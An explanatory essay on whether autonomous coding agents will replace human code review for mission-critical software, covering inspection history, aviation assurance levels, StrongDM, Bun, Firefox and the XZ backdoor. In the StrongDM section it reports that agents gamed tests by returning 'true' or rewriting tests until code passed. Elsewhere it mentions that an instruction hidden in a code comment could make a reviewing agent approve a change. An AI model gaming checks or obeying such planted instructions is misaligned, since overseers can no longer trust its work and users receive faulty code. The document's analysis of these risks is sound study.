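# Will autonomous coding agents end human code review for mission-critical software?

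## What code review is and why critical software depends on it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a software change before the team accepts it. Most large software companies practise it. It took shape in the 1970s, when people wrote and reviewed all the code. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, now produce much of the new code at some technology companies, and some teams have stopped reading what the agents produce. Engineers disagree about whether teams will also stop reading agents' code for mission-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people or stop a service that many depend on. Some predict that people will come to distrust such software if a human has edited it by hand.

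### From the inspection meeting to the pull request

Early programmers mostly worked alone and asked a colleague for help when they got stuck. The first rigorous procedure for checking code came from Michael Fagan of IBM in 1976. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described five operations, from overview to follow-up. His later work put a planning step in front of them, as Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, recount, and the six-step version is the one that most textbooks give:

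1. Planning. The moderator, who runs the inspection, checks that the material is ready and arranges the people, the room and the time.
2. Overview. The designer explains the program to the whole team. Fagan thought this unnecessary for code, since the team would normally have heard it at the earlier inspection of the design.
3. Preparation. Each member studies the documents alone, with a ranked list of the errors that recent inspections turned up and a checklist of clues for finding them. One item on the checklist for code is whether the program tests the correct condition, for instance that a switch is on and not that it is off.
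4. Inspection. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud until the team has covered every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes it, grades it as major or minor, and moves on. Nobody hunts for a solution, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time.
5. Rework. The designer or coder fixes every error in the moderator's report.
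6. Follow-up. The moderator confirms the fixes. If the rework touched more than 5% of the material, the team meets again and inspects all of it.

Fagan recommended a team of four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. A full inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. Fagan justified this time on economic grounds, because an error cost 10 to 100 times less to fix near its origin than in the last half of development. He also told managers never to use the results to appraise a programmer's performance.

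Few teams hold inspection meetings now. Research in the 1990s found that inspectors caught most defects while preparing alone, which made the meetings hard to justify. Open-source projects with contributors scattered around the world couldn't hold meetings, so they sent changes to mailing lists for review. Web tools followed, including Google's Mondrian in 2006 and GitHub in 2008. GitHub popularized the pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase.

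The author edits a separate copy of the code and uploads the changes, which automated tests then check. One or more reviewers read the changes in their own time and comment on particular lines. The author answers or revises until a reviewer approves. Google requires approval from an engineer who has checked that the code does what the author intends, an owner of that part of the codebase, and someone certified in the programming language. One person can give all three approvals, and an author who is both an owner and certified in the language needs only the first, from one colleague.

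Modern review is much lighter than an inspection. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the records of about nine million changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer, and completed the whole process in under four hours. At Fagan's rates for code (125 lines an hour for preparation, 150 for the meeting), a change of that size would have taken each of four people about twenty minutes. Google's developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, or very roughly forty minutes a change, though some of those changes were large. So today's reviewers do not obviously read faster than Fagan's inspectors did, but modern review has dropped the moderator, the other readers and the duty to trace every branch.

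### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing code. Finding defects came first for 44% of them. Improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability and consistency with the team's conventions, came first for 39%. Smaller groups ranked other reasons first: finding better solutions (17%), keeping the team aware of changes (9%), passing on knowledge (8%) and sharing ownership of the code (6%). *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues for handing review to agents, condenses the list to four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes.

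Google has the same goals for code review but ranks them differently. The early employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was welcome but secondary. *Modern code review*, Reid's (2020) summary of the Google study, lists consistency, education, better tests, accident prevention, and gatekeeping, which means protecting one team's code from another team's changes.

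Monperrus's goals for code review depend on each other, so finding defects, the first of them, is not the only one that matters for a flight computer or a set of brakes. Microsoft's programmers said that finding defects requires a fuller understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and most said that reviewers who already know the files give different and deeper comments. Fewer review comments concern defects than developers expect, and Bacchelli and Bird attribute this largely to reviewers not understanding the change well enough. If knowledge of a critical program stops spreading through a team, fewer people will be able to find its defects.

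### What coding agents do

Earlier programming assistants suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed, while a coding agent works through a whole task. Given a bug report, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it reaches a limit. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. SWE-bench, a common benchmark for these agents, is a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them in early trials, and Monperrus puts the best agents of 2026 above 80%. The human's job becomes writing the instructions and then reviewing the code to decide whether to accept it.

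Several companies have published figures for how much of their code now comes from AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall (*Cloud Next ‘26*, 2026). The share in 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). According to the trade article *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*, a second-hand source, Snap has reported a share of 65%, and Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they commit.

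Pichai's term "AI-generated" can cover both a suggestion that an engineer accepted and a program that an agent wrote from start to finish, and Google gave no breakdown. He said that the company was "now shifting" to agents, which suggests that they did not account for all of the 75%. Engineers at Google were still approving the code in April 2026, so the figure shows a change in who writes code but not yet in who approves it. These companies mostly sell search, advertising, messaging and cloud services, so their numbers are weak evidence about the software in aircraft or pacemakers.

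### Grading software by the harm it can do

Safety engineers decide how much to check a piece of software based on what would happen if it failed. Civil aviation has one of the clearest schemes, a standard called DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish jointly. Before the software work starts, a safety assessment of the aircraft system assigns the software to one of five levels. The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and document with evidence. One objective, for example, is that the source code complies with its requirements. The aim is assurance, which means confidence, justified by that evidence, that the software meets its specification and is safe.

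| Level | Failure condition | What a failure can do | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries; a crew less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew; minor injuries | 62 | 5 or 8 |
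| D | Minor | A slightly smaller safety margin | 26 | Up to 5 |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing that bears on safety | 0 | 0 |

The objectives in the last column require independence. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of source code cannot be the person who wrote it, and that the developer must document the separation. Published summaries disagree on the exact counts. Wind River, which sells software for aircraft and other embedded systems, gives the lower figures for levels A to C, and Ansys' *What is DO-178C* gives them for levels A and B, while Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the higher ones. In both sets of figures, level A, which covers the most dangerous software, has only two more objectives than level B but twelve more that need an independent checker.

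Independent review matters because programmers can repeat their own misunderstandings in their tests. Suppose a programmer believes an altitude is in feet when the requirement gives it in metres. The code and any test the programmer writes will contain the same error, so the test will pass. A second person who reads the requirement might notice. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a maker of testing tools, names undetected errors and bias as the two risks that independence reduces, and applies the principle to reviews, analysis and testing.

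In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells developers to satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software. NASA requires project managers to carry out peer reviews or inspections of plans, designs, test procedures and code, and to report the results. In these fields, review is part of the evidence that a system is fit to fly, so it carries more weight than it does for a photo-sharing app.

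### Three claims that people run together

When people say that human code review is ending, they may mean that engineers will stop reading critical code, or that the rules will stop requiring them to. Often they also make a more radical prediction, that human edits will lower trust in software. A human edit here means a change that a person types into the source code, not a change to the instructions a person gives an agent. The first claim is about what engineers do, the second about what regulators and standards bodies write, and the third about what buyers, insurers and the public believe. One can be true without the others. Monperrus, for example, wants agents to replace human review for the great majority of changes, but he would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

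An invented example illustrates the differences. A car's anti-lock brake controller measures the speed of each wheel a hundred times a second. When a reading suggests that a wheel is about to lock, the controller briefly releases the brake on that wheel. Occasionally a worn sensor produces a single false reading, and the controller releases the brake unnecessarily. The proposed fix is to wait for three such readings in a row, which only requires changing a 1 to a 3 in the source code. But the change also delays every genuine release by two hundredths of a second, which might matter on ice.

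Engineers could stop reading changes even while the rules still require review. Suppose an agent makes the change and all the tests pass. The manufacturer's procedure still calls for a second engineer to review it, so one opens the pull request, sees that the tests have passed and approves it within seconds. The file now records a review, although nobody has thought about the ice. This could happen without anyone coming to distrust human edits. The car's buyers would have trusted the 3 just as much if a colleague had typed it.

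Human review could also continue after the rules stop requiring it. A standards body might accept a computer-checked mathematical proof in place of a second engineer's review. The manufacturer could then prove that the controller waits for exactly three readings. Its engineers might still read the change, because the proof doesn't show whether three is the right number and because one of them may have to explain the change in court after a crash. They would read it the same way whether an agent or a colleague had made it.

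Trust in human edits could also fall even if the rules don't change and engineers still read the code. Suppose the car maker that buys the controller expects every change to begin in the specification, which states what the software must do. An agent then regenerates and retests the code from it. An engineer in a hurry changes the 1 to a 3 in the source but not in the specification, so the old behaviour returns the next time the agent regenerates the code. After this happens once or twice, the car maker distrusts any hand-edited version and asks for extra tests. Its engineers still read every line, but they read human-written lines most closely.

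## The case for ending human review

In June 2026 Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published what he believes is the first paper to argue that agents should replace compulsory human review altogether. He claims that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people can, and that a process in which people must review agents' code gives false assurance and cannot keep pace. He also claims that human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth.

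### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus argues that human reviewers are weak at finding defects. He cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and two co-authors, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft rarely caught deep faults in logic. A person typically reads only the lines that changed. An agent can read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function involved, then write and test a fix, at any hour. Agents can also enforce conventions on naming and documentation that older automatic checkers miss. To spread knowledge, they would explain each change when it goes in and answer questions about it later. Monperrus admits that teams would lose some of the informal talk that helps engineers share what they know, and he suggests compensating with pair programming and mentoring. Compulsory review has an advantage here because it obliges at least one colleague to look at each change, whereas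 nobody has to read an agent's explanation.

Most companies first respond to coding agents by having the agents write code and a person review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end. Agents can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error, which someone reading on a screen is unlikely to notice. Thorough checking would be exhausting, so when the code looks clean and the tests pass, the reviewer approves it. Agents also speed up writing but not reading, so the review queue grows and each review gets hastier.

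Monperrus estimates that code review takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours and often delays changes by more than a day. He cites the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues for the hours, but its medians were lower, at about 6.5% of a forty-hour week and under four hours from start to finish, so he probably overstates the burden, at least for Google. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. As agents catch more defects, human reviewers have fewer left to find, but an hour of their time costs as much as before. Eventually human review is no longer worth the money, and he thinks this is already true for routine changes.

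Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewing a change costs $100 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching a serious fault that the agents missed. If the fault would cost a shopping site $50,000, the review is worth $5 on average, and the site should drop it. If the fault would destroy a $100 million aircraft, the review is worth $10,000, not counting the lives on board. The case for ending review of routine changes therefore does not extend to critical software without much stronger evidence about what agents miss.

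Monperrus says that he offers no new experiment. His evidence for the quality of automated review comes mainly from CodeReviewer, a 2022 model, and a 2023 evaluation, both older than the agents he wants to put in charge. Today's agents are probably much better reviewers, but these papers don't measure how much better. He also cites scores on SWE-bench, which measure whether an agent can fix a reported bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice unreported ones. He acknowledges that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change, a danger human reviewers do not face, and he knows of no complete defence.

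Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, regulated code that needs a named person, novel architecture, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Flight-control software falls under at least two of these exceptions, so he does not argue that people will stop reviewing mission-critical code. He does expect agents' review to spread beyond routine changes, and the open question for him is how fast.

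### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM had already gone further than Monperrus proposes. The company sells software that controls which people and programs can reach a customer's servers and databases, so a fault could lock staff out or let an intruder in. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) described how he and two colleagues at StrongDM had worked since July 2025 under rules that barred people from writing or reviewing code. He calls this a software factory, a process in which agents write, test and release code that no person reads.

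The team began with ordinary tests, and the agents soon took shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test and do nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests as well as the code can also rewrite a test until the code passes. McCarthy's team therefore arranged the work differently:

1. People supply a specification and a set of scenarios. Each scenario describes a user's task from start to finish. An invented example is a new employee who asks for access to a payroll spreadsheet and should get it only after a manager agrees.
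2. The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase, so that the coding agents cannot fit the program to them. Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason.
3. Agents write the program from the specification.
4. Simulated users carry out the scenarios against copies of the outside services that the program depends on, such as Slack for messages and Okta for logins.
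5. A language model judges the runs. The team then works out a satisfaction score, which is the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. It replaces the usual verdict of pass or fail.
6. The agents revise the program and repeat the runs until it behaves as it should.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, writes that he understood agents had built the copies from each service's public documentation. A team member later added that they aimed for full compatibility with the code libraries that other programs use to communicate with the real services. The copies let StrongDM run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. They impressed Willison, who was surprised to find anyone building security software this way. He was less convinced by McCarthy's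 advice to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on running the models.

Hidden scenarios address a weakness in tests that agents write for their own code. The satisfaction score suits access control less well, because it is an average. If 999 runs in 1,000 succeed and the other gives a stranger access to the payroll file, the score is 99.9%. McCarthy gives no count of faults or security incidents, so outsiders cannot compare the factory's code with code that people have reviewed.

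Delinea (2026), which also sells access-control software, agreed to buy StrongDM on 15 January, three weeks before McCarthy published his account. Delinea completed the purchase on 5 March and did not mention the factory in its announcement. Two weeks later it announced a joint product with Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, for companies that run their own software factories. A person must authorise the step with a physical key before an agent can put software into service or change a sensitive setting. That person need not read the code, but the record shows who approved the step. It is unclear from the announcements whether StrongDM's own engineers still follow the two rules.

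OpenAI has tried a looser version. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that a team of three engineers, later seven, had the company's agent, Codex, write about a million lines of code for an internal product in five months. Human review was optional, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The team kept few compulsory checks because agents worked so fast that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up a lot of work. In an aircraft or a pacemaker, a mistake can do far more harm than a delay. Lopopolo also doesn't know how well the design of such a program will hold up over the years, and critical systems often stay in service for decades.

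### The Bun rewrite

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has about 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its developers merged a change of about a million lines, in which agents had translated the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Tech Enabler's *Deterministic vs probabilistic code generation* concludes that nobody reviewed the code, since no human can review a million lines in nine days.

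Agents reviewed all the code when Bun was rewritten in Rust, but a person still read part of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, ran up to 64 copies of the model Claude at once for 11 days. Two copies reviewed every line that another had written. They saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code that had compiled successfully would release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash the program. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read "a lot of the code" himself alongside the original.

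Bun was also unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the existing tests, written in a third language, ran on both. They make more than a million checks on each operating system, and Sumner merged the change only after all of them passed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well. New safety-critical software often has no older version to compare it with.

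Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. A Zig program always carries out an instruction inside an "assert" check. The Rust version used a check that the compiler removes from the finished product, along with the instruction inside it. Everything worked in the developers' test builds, but a feature broke for some users. Neither the agents nor the tests caught this fault, and a person comparing the two lines could easily have missed it too.

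Bun released the new version on 20 August, three months after the merge (Bun, 2026). By early July the team had run 11 rounds of automated security review on it and tested parts of it with billions of generated inputs. When that testing finds a fault, an agent proposes a fix and a person reviews it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. SQLite's release process gives some support to The Tech Enabler's wider point that tests alone are not enough. The database has 590 times as much test code as program code, but its developers still go through the release checklist by hand because they sometimes notice a problem even though the test passed.

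### Stannard's conditions

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard sets out when he thinks an engineer can leave code unread. His example is ShellSyntaxTree, a program that breaks a typed command into its parts. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses the result to decide whether it may run the command or must ask the user first. Stannard says ShellSyntaxTree isn't a security tool, but if it misreads a command, Netclaw could run something the user never approved. Thousands of installations depend on it, and he rarely looks at the code.

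Stannard gives three reasons. First, the program has a narrow job. It describes a command's structure without assessing whether the command is safe, and when a command is too complicated to analyse, it reports that instead of guessing. Second, it can be tested against thousands of commands with known correct answers in under a minute. Third, he also develops Netclaw, so he sees the mistakes within days and adds them to the tests.

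The anti-lock brake controller from the earlier example would meet the first condition, and good simulations might partly satisfy the second. It would fail the third, because a car maker cannot let crashes happen and learn from them, as Stannard can with commands that Netclaw misjudges in use. Stannard calls his own project a rare exception and advises engineers to read most of the code that language models write.

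### Disagreements among the advocates

Several people who accept much of Monperrus's case think he gives human judgment too small a role. Crosley, who makes this argument in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, already runs a system of the kind Monperrus recommends, with separate agents to check correctness, conventions and security. Crosley agrees that agents inspect code better than a tired person does. But they check it against a specification, and they cannot tell whether the specification is right. Monperrus would involve people only when a change is risky or an agent is unsure. Crosley thinks every substantial change needs a person beforehand, to decide what "correct" means (how many readings the brake controller should wait for, say), and afterwards, to answer for the result.

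Two years ago Addy Osmani advised programmers to read every line that an AI wrote. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) says they no longer need to, provided that every change gets some kind of review and a person owns the decision to release it. Osmani thinks how soon an industry can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are very hard for aircraft and medical devices, which on this account would be among the last to change. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, also cites Anthropic's analysis of bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Automated review of every change would have caught about a third of these bugs, which human reviewers had let through. The agents would have been a real help, but a third is well short of what Monperrus's first claim requires.

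Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that giving the reviewer's job to an agent would only automate a ritual. Laycock thinks engineers should discuss a design before anyone builds it and learn from each other by working in pairs. They would then read finished code only in exceptional cases.

Ankit Jain made a similar argument in Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review*, predicting that code review would die in 2026. Jain heads Aviator, which sells tools for teams working with coding agents. He wanted people to approve specifications and acceptance criteria, backed by layers of automatic checks, because a second agent checking the first one's work might share its blind spots. Latent Space's editor added a note that he was "not there yet."

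Jain later answered his critics in Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, where he mostly narrowed his claim rather than withdrawing it. He conceded that the tools are not ready and that nobody has settled who is accountable when an agent's code fails. He now says teams can skip the old kind of review only if they have put something better in its place before the coding starts. In a trial he reported, his team spent two days writing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, an agent wrote about 6,000 lines of code from it, and a second agent checked the result in six minutes. The second agent judged that 60 criteria passed, four failed and one passed in part. The trial shows that such checking is fast, but its accuracy remains unknown because Jain does not say whether anyone confirmed the 60 passes.

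The advocates differ most in what they would leave for people to check:

| Source | What people would still read or approve |
|---|---|
| McCarthy | No code at all |
| Latent Space (Jain) | Changes to login and permission logic or database structure, and new outside components |
| Monperrus | High-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code that needs a named person |
| Laycock | Fundamental design changes, security boundaries, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team is unsure about |
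| Stannard | Most code that language models write |

Only McCarthy rules out human reading entirely, and a fault in his product is more likely to cause a security breach than a death. *Write-Only Code*, an essay from the investment firm Heavybit, comes closest to a forecast for critical software. It predicts that people will never read a large and growing share of the code that businesses run, and suggests that teams measure the fraction they do read and work to reduce it. The essay would reserve human reading for "truly mission-critical subsystems", but it also predicts that manual review will shrink as automatic checks improve.

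Practice had not moved steadily toward ending human review by early 2026. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, developers merged more than half of agents' accepted pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written changes. However, both the trend and the comparison with human-written changes depend on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

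Agarwal and colleagues also used language models to sort 3,100 articles and forum threads about code review, and built a theory from the arguments in them. One argument is that engineers learn to review by writing code and closely reading other people's changes, so if they stop doing both for routine work, fewer of them will be able to review the dangerous changes that Monperrus and Laycock want to leave to people. The theory is based on what engineers say and has not been tested, but if it is right, human review of critical code could get worse even where the rules still require it.

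## The case that human edits will come to be distrusted

Some people predict that once agents write and check almost all code, engineers will stop trusting changes typed by their colleagues and see them as the weak point of the system. FindTube's *271 Vulnerabilities*, the transcript of a spring 2026 video talk by a commentator known as NateBJones, is the fullest statement of this forecast. He argues that "the trust model is going to flip". Engineers used to trust code because a competent person wrote it, and he expects them to trust it in future because it survived a machine's search for flaws. Human authorship would then be "one more source of unverified risk".

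This view has little published support. MindStudio's *Human-Written Code vs AI-Reviewed Code* credits Jones, and its *Human Authorship vs Machine Scrutiny* follows the talk almost point by point, so neither is independent support. MindStudio sells a tool that builds applications from written specifications, and would gain if customers stopped editing code themselves. Other writers hold parts of the view. Collins, in *Collectively speaking humans have always been terrible at programming*, calls most software engineers "objectively terrible programmers". A blogger asks in *Programming After AI* whether people can still build systems but can no longer fully secure them without machines. Either could be right without buyers coming to distrust hand-edited software.

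The separate prediction that developers will stop reading code is more common. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from the security firm Trail of Bits, disputes this prediction but reports that it came up repeatedly at an invitation-only meeting of AI engineers in New York.

### The forecast in five steps

Jones presents the change as a single flip. Spelled out in full, the forecast needs five things to happen:

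1. Agents' error rates fall below people's. Models improve every few months and engineers do not, so eventually an agent's change is less likely to contain a serious fault than a person's.
2. Records show who made each change. Companies log which model wrote each line and from what instructions, and the log also exposes the lines that no model wrote.
3. The human edit becomes the least-checked part of the system. Agents' changes all pass through the same tests, simulations and searches for flaws. People step in mainly during emergencies, when they are in a hurry and skip some of the checks.
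4. Buyers and insurers ask about it. Investigators trace a few bad failures to hand edits. A hospital then asks its supplier how many hand edits a product contains, and an insurer charges more for them.
5. A norm forms. Suppliers ban hand edits so that they never have to answer the question, and an engineer who makes one has to justify it.

Jones himself is more cautious than this. He qualifies his prediction with "not all code and not tomorrow", and he thinks good engineers still understand what a system is for much better than models do.

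### Human error and lost evidence

A buyer could distrust a hand edit for two reasons. First, if people make more mistakes than agents, a line that a person typed is more likely to be wrong. Second, tests, reviews and proofs apply to one exact version of a program, and an edit made outside the usual process produces a version that nobody has checked.

Suppose the software for a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein passes 40,000 tests on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer corrects one line directly in the source code and ships the result. Even if the correction is perfect, the tests were run on Monday's version. Someone has to run them again, or show that the new line cannot affect the results of any they skip.

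Heavybit describes a similar custom among people who run servers. Good teams create their servers automatically from a recorded recipe. If someone logs in to a live server and works on it by hand, the team treats that server as "tainted" and replaces it with a fresh copy. The team does this even if that person is the best engineer in the company, because it can no longer be sure that the recipe describes the server. Makers of certified code generators forbid hand edits to the generated code for much the same reason.

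Rerunning every check on the edited program would restore the lost evidence, which would satisfy a buyer worried only about that. A buyer worried about human error would still have some cause for concern, because checks miss things. Lost evidence is just as much of a problem when an agent skips the process, so it is a reason to distrust unchecked edits by anyone. Of the two concerns, only human error is a reason to distrust people's edits in particular.

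### The Firefox findings

Jones and MindStudio rest their case mainly on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so attackers study it closely. Mozilla has defended Firefox for years with automated testing, an internal security team and payments to outsiders who report flaws.

In February 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox. Anthropic reports that the model found one within twenty minutes. It was a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with malicious data. Over two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 security vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it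 fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed the 22 in Firefox 148 and announced the result on 6 March, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Firefox 150 followed in April with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Mozilla announced the number in *The zero-days are numbered* and gave the details in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It rated 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity flaw is one that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. Of the recently fixed flaws that Mozilla described, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

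Mozilla's engineers told the model that a particular part of the code contained a bug, and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The model could run its own tests, so it could discard any suspected bug it couldn't reproduce. Earlier models had only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. Mozilla credits the rise from 22 to 271 both to better models and to a system it had built in the meantime, which ran many of these searches in parallel.

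These findings are strong evidence that expert reviewers can miss serious flaws in important software for decades, but they aren't evidence that agents write safer code than people. To show that, someone would have to run the same search on a comparable agent-written browser and count the flaws in both. Even MindStudio concedes that AI-written code often isn't better than human code. It claims that a machine's search makes code more trustworthy, and such a search can cover a person's edit as easily as an agent's.

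People also made the repairs. Mozilla had the model draft a patch for each bug, but its engineers usually couldn't use the draft as written, according to TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. One engineer wrote each fix and another reviewed it. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, so human edits made Firefox safer. Anthropic, which has reason to promote its models, advises developers to examine an AI-written patch as strictly as one from any outside contributor.

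Human engineers had also already blocked some of the model's attacks. Mozilla's logs showed many attempts to break out of the browser's protected area by tampering with shared objects. These failed because engineers had locked those objects after human researchers reported similar attacks. Mozilla also says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It wants people to remain able to understand critical software, and warns that greater use of AI in development could make this harder.

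### The XZ Utils backdoor

People can also damage software on purpose. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was a maintainer who could publish releases.

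In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version that contained a backdoor. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression. The build script that activated it was only in the archive that Linux distributors download, not in the repository. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded the library, so anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

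Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but very few machines in everyday use.

Jia Tan's backdoor shows that a good record and a maintainer's title do not make a person's changes safe, but not that an agent's changes would have been safer. It was deliberate sabotage, so it isn't evidence of how often honest engineers make mistakes. A saboteur with the same authority could have told an agent to write the backdoor, or hidden instructions where an agent would read them.

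Lost evidence is the better reason for concern here. Developers who had inspected the repository had not inspected what the distributors built, because the release archive differed from the repository. An automatic comparison of the two would have found the extra script whether a person or an agent had written it. But release archives often contained generated files that the repository lacked, so someone would still have had to review the differences.

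### A worked example of mixed authorship

A small number of human edits could come to account for a large share of serious faults. Suppose, for illustration, a critical system receives 2,000 changes in a year. Agents make 1,900 of them, and one in 10,000 of the agents' changes carries a serious fault. People make the other 100, and one in 1,000 of theirs does. The expected number of serious faults is 0.19 from agents (1,900 ÷ 10,000) and 0.10 from people (100 ÷ 1,000), or 0.29 in all. People would make 5% of the changes but account for about a third of the expected faults.

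An inspector who can read only 100 changes should therefore read human ones, because 100 human changes contain 0.10 expected faults, compared with 0.01 in 100 agent changes. If people were 19 times as likely as agents to introduce a fault, their 5% of the changes would account for half of all faults.

Now suppose that engineers and agents make mistakes equally often, and that the tenfold gap exists only because people skip checks that catch nine faults in every ten. If the company puts human edits through the same checks instead of banning them, their fault rate also falls to one in 10,000. The 100 human changes then account for 0.01 of the 0.20 expected faults, or 5%, which matches their share of the work.

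The gap could also arise because people get the hardest work. Suppose that agents had tried and failed to make the 100 human changes, and that they would have introduced serious faults into such changes at a rate of one in 500. Giving those changes back to agents would raise the expected total of serious faults from 0.29 to 0.39. A buyer who saw only the two fault rates would blame people, and would make the system more dangerous by insisting on a ban on human edits.

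### How far the forecast has come

People disagree about whether agents' error rates have fallen below those of humans. Loker (2026), in *Nobody is going to read the code*, says AI tools are still much worse than people at writing correct code. Loker writes for CodeRabbit, which sells automated review and so benefits when people believe this. Loker nevertheless expects most developers to stop looking at code within a year.

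Records of authorship are at an early stage. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, propose a record of the models, prompts and datasets behind a program, like the component lists some software suppliers already provide. They want it for auditing code that is largely AI-written, but a record covering every line would also show which ones people wrote. Human and AI contributions are often hard to separate, though. An engineer may accept 40 lines from an agent and change two of them, and it isn't obvious whose edit that is.

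Two of the teams described earlier already ban hand-written code, though not out of distrust. McCarthy writes that StrongDM's rule began as "just a hunch", an experiment to see how far the team could get. Lopopolo explains that the OpenAI team chose its ban to work faster. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what tool or instruction it lacked and had Codex add it, which they might not have done if they could have fixed the code themselves. Hand edits would now be unusual at both companies, and neither company's process was designed to check them, so the third step could happen without anyone intending it.

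Insurers have so far moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, the largest American framework for commercial insurance policies has included an exclusion that insurers can choose to apply for harm tied to the output of generative AI, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Writing More Code Than Humans Can Review*. This shows that insurers may well care how a product was made, but at present they are worried about the AI's work. Balić (2025), in *Outcome Liability*, predicts that authorship will stop mattering altogether and that liability will fall on whoever operates the software. Operators would then want proof that the code works, regardless of who or what wrote it.

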